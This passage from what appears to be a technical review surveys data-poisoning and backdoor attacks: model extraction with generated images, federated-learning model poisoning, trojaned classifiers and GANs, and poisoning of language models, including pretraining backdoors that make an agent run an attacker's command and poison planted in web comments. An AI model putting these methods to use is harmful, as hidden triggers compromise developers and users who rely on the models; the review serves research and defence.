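| CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 80.6 | 67.2 | 38.3 |
| Skin cancer (two classes) | 92.3 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| BBC news topics | 95.5 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 74.8 |
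| Film reviews (two classes) | 86.7 | 85.5 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 62.4 |

With augmentation, the copies come within eight points of those made from the victim's own data, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is 18 points without it.

Augmentation also helped the other two attacks. On CIFAR-10, the share of reconstructed pictures that the victim's model classified correctly rose from 53.7% to 60.8%. Membership inference accuracy rose from 33.6% to 72.6%, but the AUC rose only from 0.49 to 0.54, so the attack still ranked members above non-members little better than chance, which would give 0.5.

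Ye and colleagues give no separate results for the filter. They offer a proof that it brings the generated distribution $Q$ closer to the real one $P$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\int P\log(P/Q)$. But the proof omits the part of the integral over the region from which the filter removes examples. If real examples occur there, $Q$ is zero where $P$ is not, and the divergence is infinite. The filter may still be useful, but it can throw out unusual examples along with mistakes.

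All three steps send inputs to the victim's finished model. A poisoner has to act before that model exists, and so has nothing to query unless the victim already runs an earlier version. Much of the information comes from the victim model's answers. Random pixels contain nothing about animals or vehicles, yet training on them with the victim's answers as labels produced a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right 38% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Even the column without augmentation overstates what a poisoner could achieve, because the attacker has already used the victim's model in step 1 to discard bad pictures.

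A poisoner could replace some of this help by using CLIP or another public classifier to check the labels, and could easily add noise without knowing where the victim's decision boundary lies. Ye and colleagues did not test these substitutes.

### Where prompted images fall short

The extraction results are the most direct measure here of how well prompted pictures replace real ones in training a surrogate. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on prompted pictures without augmentation reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for one trained on the victim's images. These accuracies must have been measured on real test images, since the victim's model would correctly classify every generated picture that survives step 1.

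Part of this gap comes from quantity, as the first classifier had only about 250 pictures per class and the second had thousands. When Ye and colleagues doubled the number of generated pictures per class from 150 to 300, with augmentation, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.3%. An attacker could generate far more. Using a second text-to-image model, Openjourney, made little difference (81.8%). Gradient matching also needs a surrogate whose gradients resemble the victim's, and accuracy is only a rough guide to that resemblance.

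Public benchmarks may also make generators look better than they are, because the generators could have been trained on them. Ye and colleagues therefore made a small private dataset from ten videos of dogs, cats and birds. The copied model reached 86.1% accuracy, so memorised benchmark images can't fully explain the generators' success. But pictures of dogs, cats and birds are common on the web, so these animals are still easy subjects for a web-trained generator, even if it hasn't seen the private images.

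Specialised images are a harder test. On the skin-cancer task, prompted images without augmentation scored 81.6%, slightly less than random pixels labelled by the victim's model. The generator therefore gave no measurable benefit until the attacker explored the victim's decision boundary. The images were only 32 pixels wide, too small to show fine detail, so the result is weak evidence about full-size medical scans. It does suggest that an attacker with the victim's help can get a good score even when the generator represents the subject poorly. Poisoners don't get that help, and they would most need a substitute for private medical data.

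Generated pictures can also have the wrong labels. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, CLIP recognised the requested object or style in more than 92% of the pictures from unpoisoned models, an error rate of up to 8%. Some of those errors are probably CLIP's own. An attacker who needs 50 base samples could find the mislabelled pictures by eye and would have to replace about four. If an attacker instead uses the pictures to estimate a mean gradient, as in gradient cancelling, the mislabelled ones bias the estimate.

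Ambiguous class names cause worse errors. ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine. If the attacker prompts for the wrong one, every picture in the class shows the wrong object, and any surrogate trained on those pictures learns the wrong object for that class. An attacker who has only the class names, without example images, may not notice the mistake.

Lack of variety is harder to see. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) surveys what happens when developers repeatedly train generative models on generated data. With each round, common patterns become more common and rare ones fade, so the output grows more uniform. An attacker who samples once from a public generator does not repeat this training, so the findings suggest that the samples will be less varied than real images but don't show by how much.

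One of the causes they describe does apply to a single round. Language models have a temperature setting, and values below 1 favour likely outputs. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results. If a choice has a 1% probability and the only alternative has 99%, the rare choice falls to

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2+0.99^2}\approx0.0001,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. Image generators have a comparable setting, the strength with which the prompt guides the picture. Strong guidance gives clearer pictures of the requested class and fewer odd ones.

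Losing rare cases does little harm to the base samples, since the attacker needs only a few dozen good ones. It harms a surrogate more, because a classifier that has seen only clear examples learns little about borderline ones, which is the reason Ye and colleagues give for their augmentation step. Losing rare cases also distorts any estimate of the poison's effect. A backdoor tested on generated pictures of fully visible, centred dogs may fail on a real dog half hidden behind a fence. In a targeted attack, the attacker may miss the few unusual clean examples that would protect the target from the poison.

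### Detecting generated images in a training set

If generated pictures differ from real ones, the victim might be able to remove them before training. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot, to identify their generated data, and it found about half. They don't report how often it mistook real data for generated data. A purpose-built detector might do better, and both chatbots and image generators have improved since.

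A detector's error rates also say something about the total variation distance $\Delta$, on which the earlier worst-case bound depends. "The detector flags this picture" is an event, so its probability can't differ between generated and real pictures by more than $\Delta$:

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{generated}]-\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{real}].$$

If GPT-4o flagged half the generated pictures and, say, 10% of real ones, $\Delta$ would be at least 0.4. The bound in the earlier example becomes uninformative once $\Delta$ exceeds 2 in a million, so it doesn't guarantee that an attack with a general-purpose generator will work.

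Removing half the generated pictures may not help the victim much. An attacker who wants 50 to survive can submit about 100, unless the victim responds to flagged pictures by rejecting everything from their source. The victim also loses real pictures to false alarms. In a dataset of a million images, 50 of them generated, a detector with these error rates would remove 25 generated pictures and about 100,000 real ones.

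Shan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested general poison filters against Nightshade. One filter removes pictures on which a clean model has an unusually high loss. It caught 47% of 300 poisoned pictures while flagging 10% of clean ones. With the remaining 159, the attack's success fell by less than 5%. The filter for mismatched captions, which had caught 89% of the crude poison, also caught only 47% of Nightshade's. A detector of generated images would be the wrong tool for Nightshade's poisoned pictures, because they are altered photographs. An attacker can thus use generated pictures to design the poison without submitting any of them.

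Some victims add generated pictures on purpose, as in the study by Xiang and colleagues, so they can't filter them all out. They can still look for triggers, but people are little help with that. Twenty participants were shown one poisoned picture among five and failed to pick it out 80% of the time, the same rate as guessing. An automatic method that uses a diffusion model to clean the pictures lowered the attack's success rate on a small version of CIFAR-10 from 98.3% to 78.3%.

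An attacker may also benefit if the victim trains on images from a public generator. Anyone who guesses the prompts and settings can draw fresh samples from the generated part of the training distribution, even if the images poorly resemble real ones.

The attacker can also tamper with the generator. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), an altered diffusion model produces pictures that fit the user's prompts but carry hidden triggers, and classifiers trained on those pictures inherit the backdoor. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) uses a visible trigger, an 8-by-8-pixel magenta square. In one version, the square appears on pictures that otherwise show the requested class, so the labels are correct. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers through Stable Diffusion in a similar way. Its supplement describes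 victims who train on generated pictures plus 8% of the real images in a benchmark such as CIFAR-10. An attacker who controls the generator doesn't need to imitate the victim's data, because the victim uses that generator to produce it.

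## Stand-in data drawn from the victim's own model

In Ye and colleagues' extraction attack, the attacker used a trained model to correct images generated from prompts. Other attackers get most of their information from the victim's model, because a trained model contains traces of its training data. They need a copy of the model, which they can get if the victim publishes it or trains it jointly with outsiders.

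Joint training is usually federated learning, the setting of *The Gradient Puppeteer*. In each round, a server sends the current shared model, called the global model, to some of the clients, which are participants such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in the parameters. The server adds the average of these updates to the global model. A malicious client therefore receives successive versions of a model trained on other people's data.

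That client can train on poisoned examples, which is data poisoning in the strict sense, or make up a harmful update directly, which is called model poisoning. Many federated attacks combine the two.

### Training a generator against the shared model

A GAN's discriminator normally learns from real images. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) showed that a malicious participant can use the shared model as the discriminator instead. Suppose the attacker wants handwritten 3s. The generator produces an image, the shared model returns its confidence that the image is a 3, and the attacker adjusts the generator to raise that confidence. Meanwhile, honest clients keep training the shared model on real 3s, which makes it better at recognizing them.

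Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) turned this into a poisoning attack in *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets*. The attacker behaves like an ordinary client while the GAN learns to imitate the other clients' examples, then uses the imitations to compute a poisoned update and scales it up. Scaling offsets the server's averaging. If the server averages 100 updates, each counts for a hundredth, so multiplying the poisoned update by 100 restores its full effect. The global model reached more than 80% accuracy on both its normal task and the attacker's.

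*PoisonGAN* (2021) uses the same idea for backdoors and for label flipping, in which the attacker gives examples of one class the label of another. It reports that both attacks work. In *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*, Hao, Hussain and colleagues also use a GAN to imitate other clients' data. They criticize earlier security tests of federated learning for assuming that attackers know the data distribution.

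Zhang and colleagues describe the generated images as prototypical samples, which is less than a sampling oracle provides. The shared model scores an image on how much it looks like a 3, not on whether it differs from the previous 3. If a class contains only one person's face, a typical example may be close to the real data. But for a class like "dog", the generator can score well by producing only one kind of dog.

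### Harmful updates without realistic images

For an availability attack, the images don't have to be realistic. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (*Fabricated Flips*, 2022) assume an attacker who has no data and can't see other clients' updates. They first tried sending random parameters, but mKrum, a common filter that keeps the updates closest to the others, let through only 2.6% of these on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. They then developed two ways to make synthetic training images from the global model.

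In the first, DFA-R, the attacker passes a random image through a single filter layer and adjusts the layer until the global model finds all classes equally likely. In the second, DFA-G, the attacker picks a class, trains a generator to make images that the model does not assign to that class, and labels them all as that class anyway. Either way, the attacker trains the global model on these images and submits the result. To get past filters, the attacker adds a penalty to the training loss,

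$$\|\theta-\theta_t\|-\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current global model and $\theta_{t-1}$ the previous one. The penalty discourages a change much larger than the last one the global model went through.

The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with ten clients chosen at random each round. The table shows the global model's highest accuracy (%) during the attack, averaged over four defences. The LIE, Fang and Min-Max attacks use other clients' updates or real data.

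| Dataset | No attack or defence | LIE | Fang | Min-Max | DFA-R | DFA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 82 | 70.3 | 58.4 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| SVHN | 86 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 33.4 | 47.4 | 43.8 |

On the first two datasets, the attacks without data did about as much damage as the best attack with more information. On SVHN, Min-Max was about ten points ahead. The defences can also lower accuracy, so the attacks don't account for the whole drop. Huang and colleagues note that the defence that takes the median of the updates does badly on CIFAR-10 even without an attack when clients hold different kinds of data.

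In another test, the attacker used real images with the same false label in place of the synthetic ones and did less damage. The synthetic images were designed to do harm, so this doesn't mean that they resemble the training data better. DFA-R designs them by training a filter, but on CIFAR-10 the training made little difference. With an untrained random filter, DFA-R reduced accuracy by 50.0% of its original value under mKrum, compared with 50.8% for the full method, and the results under the other defences were similarly close. On Fashion-MNIST, training the filter roughly doubled the damage under two of the four defences.

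The attack in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) uses no images. Its fake clients choose a random direction at the start, up or down for each parameter, and push the global model that way in every round. Earlier attacks often reversed direction between rounds, so their updates partly cancelled out. If each round moves a parameter by $a$, 1,000 rounds in the same direction move it by $1{,}000a$, while 1,000 rounds in random directions typically move it by only about $\sqrt{1{,}000}\,a\approx32a$. A defence that weakens each push may therefore still fail against a consistent attacker. The attack broke eight defences on five datasets and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. In most cases it did more damage than earlier attacks that were given access to every honest client's local model.

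The server's best protection may be some real data of its own. Huang and colleagues propose a defence that runs each submitted model on a small labelled reference set and rejects models that favour one class or lack confidence. On Fashion-MNIST, this kept accuracy under DFA-G within two points of the 82% measured without an attack, though DFA-R still lowered it by about ten points. In the *XFED* (2026) tests, a defence with a small trusted dataset on the server stopped both that paper's attack and the others it was compared with.

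### A backdoor from traffic signs or noise

Backdoor attackers have a harder task than availability attackers, because the model must stay accurate on ordinary inputs. Li, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DarkFed*, show that a malicious client can manage this with unrelated images. Let $\theta$ be the global model, $\theta'$ the attacker's altered copy and $p$ the trigger. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_{x\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta'),\,F(x;\theta)\big)+\sum_{x\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+p;\theta'),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),$$

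where $D_c$ and $D_p$ contain any images the attacker happens to have. The first sum keeps the copy's answers close to the original model's, and the second teaches it the trigger. The attacker doesn't need correct labels, because the global model's own outputs take their place.

A linear model shows why meaningless images can preserve what a model has learned. If a model computes weighted sums of 3,072 pixel values, then matching its outputs on 3,072 random noise images fixes every weight. Deep networks are not linear, so matching outputs on noise constrains them less, which also leaves room for the backdoor.

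Li and colleagues first tested this on single finished models. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for each kind of image the attacker used.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 victim | CIFAR-100 victim | Traffic-sign victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the victim's dataset | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| From another task (traffic signs for the first two, CIFAR-100 for the third) | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Random pixels, widely spread values | 98.4 | 96.7 | 99.4 |
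| Random pixels, values near the middle | 79.6 | 75.3 | 83.5 |

Accuracy on clean images was at most about one percentage point lower than with the victim's own data. The last row suggests that variety in the images matters more than meaning.

In the federated tests, 20 of 100 clients were fake. To get past filters, Li and colleagues added penalties that make the fake clients' updates resemble honest ones in size and direction. On CIFAR-10, with traffic signs as the attacker's images, the backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time on average across five ways of combining the updates. The best comparison attack, which used real CIFAR-10 data, succeeded 98.6% of the time. With noise instead of traffic signs, the success rate was close to 90%. Against one of the filters, the success rate was at least 94% on all three datasets even when only 5% of clients were fake.

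The share of clients that were malicious mattered more than their data. When attackers with real data controlled 1% of the clients, their backdoors succeeded less than 1% of the time, even against a defence that only limits the size of each update. Li and colleagues did not test their attack at 1%. They argue that real attackers rarely control more than 1% of genuine clients but can add fake clients to raise their share. But in a system with 10,000 genuine clients, an attacker would need about 530 fake ones to reach 5% and 2,500 to reach 20%.

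Their simulations also start from a nearly finished model. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) compared backdoor attacks in idealised and practical conditions. The attacks were much less reliable when the server picked clients at random and the clients' data differed. Adding more poison did not always make the attacks stronger. Some attacks remained dangerous, especially on text.

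Some recent attacks with fake clients still depend on real data. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the fake clients train on "virtual" data that the attacker makes by altering real images held by compromised clients. By default, the attacker controls 20 of the 50 genuine clients, and each of those 20 supplies five fake ones.

### Reconstructing inputs from a released model

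An attacker can also download a finished model, add a backdoor and republish it. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) do this without the model's training data, using substitute data they reconstruct from the model. This is not strictly data poisoning, because the attacker alters the model and never touches the victim's training set.

The attack has three steps:

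1. The attacker chooses a region of the input for the trigger, such as a small logo shape, and adjusts its pixels until they strongly activate a chosen neuron inside the network.
2. For each class, the attacker adjusts an input until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence, and smooths it to remove noise. For a face-recognition model, the starting point is the average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset.
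3. The attacker retrains the later layers on these inputs with their own classes as labels, and on copies with the trigger labelled as the target class.

The reconstructed faces usually don't look like the people they stand for. A linear classifier that separates two classes by a weighted sum of pixels shows why. Its confidence always rises fastest in the direction of its weights $v$, so the reconstruction is the starting image plus a multiple of $v$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the reconstruction reveals only one direction out of 3,072, and everything else comes from the starting image. A deep network reveals more, but still mainly the features that help it tell classes apart.

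The stand-in data was enough for retraining. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points across four models that recognise faces, speech, age or the sentiment of a sentence. The trigger worked on 91–100% of inputs from the original datasets and 89–100% of inputs from other sources. Liu and colleagues also altered a driving model, which then steered off the road in a simulator when it passed a billboard with the trigger.

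They had first tried retraining the face model on real photographs from a different collection, with the trigger added. The backdoor worked on 99% of faces from that collection but on only 36% of faces from the model's original dataset. The full attack, which used reconstructed inputs, worked on 95.5% of faces from the original dataset. The two methods differ in more than their data, since the earlier one was designed to change the model's weights as little as possible. Still, the result suggests that unnatural inputs reconstructed from the victim's model can be more useful than real photographs from a different collection.

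### A backdoor in a generator, made from its own samples

Generators are easier to retrain without data than classifiers, because their inputs are random numbers. An attacker who modifies a classifier has to guess what pictures it will receive, but a typical GAN takes a vector $z$ from a standard normal distribution, which the attacker can sample exactly and as often as they like.

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, use this to make a generator $G^*$ that behaves like the original $G$ except on one secret input $z_{\text{trig}}$, for which it produces a chosen image $x_{\text{target}}$. The loss has two parts:

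$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G^*(z)-G(z)\|^2\big]+\lambda\,\big\|G^*(z_{\text{trig}})-x_{\text{target}}\big\|^2.$$

The first part keeps ordinary outputs the same, using the original generator's samples in place of its training data. The second measures how closely the output matches the chosen image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The attacker either retrains the existing network (ReD) or adds new units to its layers and trains only those (ReX).

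The table compares these attacks with two that need the original training data: TrAIL, from the same paper, and BAAAN, an earlier attack. The target error is the squared distance between the chosen image and the generator's output on the secret input. FID measures how far the generator's ordinary images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Attack | Uses training data | Target error, MNIST | FID, MNIST | Target error, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
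|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.7 | – | 51.4 |
| BAAAN | yes | 0.143 | 9.7 | 1.023 | 54.3 |
| TrAIL | yes | 0.156 | 7.9 | 2.261 | 53.6 |
| ReD | no | 0.008 | 7.0 | 0.003 | 51.5 |
| ReX | no | 0.407 | 7.0 | 0.003 | 51.6 |

All these target errors are tiny. The target was a cartoon devil's face, and the closest of a million samples from the clean CIFAR-10 generator was at a squared distance of 1,078 from it. On CIFAR-10, the attacks without training data reproduced the devil far more accurately than those with it, and changed the generator's ordinary images less. Real data give no advantage here because the attacker wants to preserve the generator's behaviour, including its faults, and samples from the generator show that behaviour exactly.

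Rawat and colleagues also altered StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces, so that it could produce a stop sign. This took less than a day on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41 days to train StyleGAN originally. The pixel values of StyleGAN's ordinary faces changed by just over 2% on average.

For most of the altered generators, a million random outputs contained nothing resembling the target image. A defender who knows what the target looks like can search for an input that produces it. On the two GANs in the table, this search exposed ReD but not ReX. The attacker has to control or predict the random input to make the target appear, but Rawat and colleagues argue that a company could be harmed merely by learning that its generator can produce such an image.

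### Attackers who act before a model exists

In all these attacks, access to a model replaces access to data, though the model doesn't always supply realistic samples. It can evaluate a generator's images, as in *PoisonGAN*, or produce outputs for unrelated images, as in *DarkFed*. For the four uses of data described at the start, this means the attacker no longer needs to train a surrogate and can often do without stand-ins for the clean examples.

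A malicious federated client can train on noise without anyone noticing, because clients keep their training data to themselves. But an attacker who contributes pictures to an ordinary dataset as base samples has to expect that people or filters will look at them. The reconstructed faces of Liu and colleagues would make poor clean-label poison, because they usually don't look like the people named in their labels.

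An attacker who plants images on the web for a victim to collect can't use the victim's model to learn about the data, because that model doesn't exist yet. This also limits Ye and colleagues' method. Federated attackers have a milder version of the problem. Huang and colleagues found that their attack was relatively weak in the first rounds of training, when the global model was still too poor to guide it.

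The attacker can draw stand-in data from the victim's model if the victim already runs an earlier version, such as last month's spam filter, that the attacker can copy or query. The same applies if the victim starts from a public model and trains it further, although the attacker can't learn about data the victim adds later from that model. The experiments above don't test either case, because their attackers submit updates or alter the model directly instead of adding examples to someone else's training set. If the victim is training a first model on private data, the attacker has to get information about the distribution from somewhere else.

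## Poisoning language models with public or generated text

An attacker who wants to poison a language model can often find text like its training data on the public web. Developers first pretrain such a model on a huge collection of general text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. An attacker may not know which pages a company keeps or how it mixes its sources, but can still draw samples from something close to the pretraining distribution. Fine-tuning data is harder to match because companies usually assemble it themselves and keep it private.

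The pretraining attacks in this section also need less data than most attacks on images. The attacker needs only text that links a trigger or a claim to the desired behaviour, with no surrogate model or gradients. In this respect, the attacks resemble dirty-label backdoors with fixed triggers, which use data only as base samples.

### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that means hundreds of millions of words. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model instead.

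In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice the usual amount of clean text, and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

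The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters from a real document in the Pile, a public text collection, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

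This is probably because ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so extra clean text gives the model no evidence against what it learns from the poison. The one-poison backdoor similarly uses a direction that the clean data do not use.

The study provides less evidence on whether the poison has to match the victim's text. According to Anthropic's summary, each poisoned document opens with text from a training document, so the base samples came from the training distribution, and the researchers did not try any others. But an outsider could have copied the same openings from the public collection. The openings are also a small part of the poison, averaging about 500 characters, or perhaps 125 tokens, in documents that average 1,680 tokens. A close match therefore seems unlikely to matter much for this behaviour, though only a test with unrelated openings could confirm this.

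Souly and colleagues found that the success of a second backdoor, which makes a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They did not test whether either pretraining backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

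### Harder behaviours and competing text

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their victim is an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer, and the backdoor makes it run a command of the attacker's choice. The backdoor also has to survive three stages of clean fine-tuning.

The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of attacks that use a rare string as the trigger. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if the agent produces the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A dash means the paper reports no such run.

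| Model parameters | Pretraining tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0 | – | 20.8 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4 | 0.8 |

With a more ordinary trigger, a company's name in a file path, 250 documents were not enough at any of the three model sizes, so 250 is not a general threshold for backdoors. It is unclear whether each behaviour needs its own fixed number of documents regardless of model size. The same 50,000 documents gave very different results at different sizes, but each figure comes from a single run. In another test with the rare string, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same settings ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

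Other kinds of poison have to compete with clean text on the same subject. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, which the web already covers extensively. They added poison equal to between 0.001% and 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and the models shifted towards the attacker's choice. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of that shift, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens and the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for their smallest model to 92.7% for their largest. Competition from clean text is only one possible explanation for the opposite trends, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

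For an availability attack, the share of poison matters directly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on randomly corrupted data. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If $n$ of $N$ documents of equal length contain poison, then $\varepsilon=n/N$, and for a given $C$ and $a$ the same $n$ does less damage as $N$ grows. An attacker who wants to ruin a model's general quality therefore can't rely on a few hundred documents.

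### Poison written by language models

Hu and colleagues come closer than any of the image studies to testing an attacker who has only a generative model. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim's clean data, architecture or fine-tuning. The attacker uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to write poison documents on thousands of computing topics in many styles. The victim pretrains on FineWeb, a public collection of real web text.

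In one test, this poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly half a million documents. When prompts contained the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command in 50.9% of single attempts, and it did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Poison from a general-purpose generator can thus work on a model that otherwise learns from real text. The generator had learned from large amounts of text, so it could write plausible technical documents without any from the victim.

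Hu and colleagues also compared two forms of generated poison. One imitates conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger, and the other states the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. The conversations look more like the text the agent processes in use, but they succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for the prose. One likely reason is that the attacker doesn't know how the developer will format conversations, so the imitations use other formats, while the prose doesn't depend on format. These results suggest that an attacker with a rough idea of the victim's data may do better with general text than with an inaccurate copy.

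The paper doesn't compare generated poison with human-written poison, so it doesn't show whether generated documents work as well as real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the test prompts for both triggers, using the same procedure but different topics. Real users' requests may resemble the poison less, so the backdoor might succeed less often on them.

The text must also reach the training set. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts short questions and answers in the comment sections of web pages, and passed the pages through Dolma 3's filters. About 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived, slightly fewer than the 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Most pages don't have comments, and text extraction loses some comments. Allowing for both, Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would end up in the training set. At that rate,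 getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Natural-sounding poison is therefore more likely to survive rewriting than the random tokens that Souly and colleagues used.

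### Fine-tuning on private examples

Attackers have used language models to write fine-tuning poison since at least 2023. In AutoPoison, Shu and colleagues gave a model ordinary instructions with a hidden request added, such as to mention a certain brand, and used its answers as poisoned examples. Virtual prompt injection, from the same year, used models to write both the questions about a chosen topic and the slanted answers. Fifty-two such examples, or 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, raised the share of negative answers about one politician from 0% to 40%. In both attacks, the poison could easily match the victim's fine-tuning data because language models had also written most of that data.

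A model can also help hide poison rather than supply missing data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, CodeBreaker, in which a language model rewrites insecure code so that automatic checks miss it.

Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Their fine-tuning backdoor made an assistant comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They took the questions from a public benchmark and used language models to write the harmful answers. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate.

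However, besides poison and unrelated clean data, these experiments included, for every poisoned example, a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a study of poison that works poorly on its own, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that such contrasting examples can matter a great deal.

In one of their experiments, the poison consisted of 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name "Michael", and each answer was an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. A model trained only on these examples answered unrelated questions from "Michael" in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests with other people's names and current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. The model rarely wrote that way when the question came from someone with another name.

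Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. A simplified version has two features, the task (naming a bird) and the trigger ("Michael"), with weights $a$ and $b$. Suppose the task is three times as strong a feature, so that the model's tendency to show the trait on a poisoned example is $3a+b$. Training needs this to equal 1 and prefers small weights, which gives

$$a=0.3,\qquad b=0.1.$$

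An unrelated question from "Michael" contains only the trigger and scores 0.1. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they require $3a=0$. The model must then set $b=1$, and the unrelated question scores 1. The problem is similar to the entanglement of triggers with image features described earlier, and clean examples like these remove it.

The number of poisoned examples still matters. In a version with another model, the rate was 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples but only 7.7% with 100, for the same total amount of data. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect by itself. The same poison may therefore do almost nothing in one dataset and create a strong backdoor in another, which is a new problem for an attacker who cannot see the fine-tuning set.

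### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through generated data that shows no sign of the trait. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student then named that animal more often when asked for its favourite. They called this subliminal learning and found that it requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

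A short calculation shows why a shared base might matter. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's output on some input. The teacher has parameters $\theta_0+v$, where $v$ is the small change that gives it the trait, and the student starts at $\theta_0$. The outputs differ by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top Jv$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and $v$ is

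$$\eta\,v^\top J^\top Jv=\eta\,\|Jv\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. The argument fails for a student with a different base, because its parameters and $J$ are different. It applies only loosely to the experiment above, in which a prompt gives the teacher its trait and the student sees sampled numbers rather than the full output.

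With subliminal learning, an attacker doesn't have to know what the victim's examples look like, but does have to generate the poison with the victim's base model, which is easy if the victim fine-tunes a public one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that can cross from one model family to another. The strength of that effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

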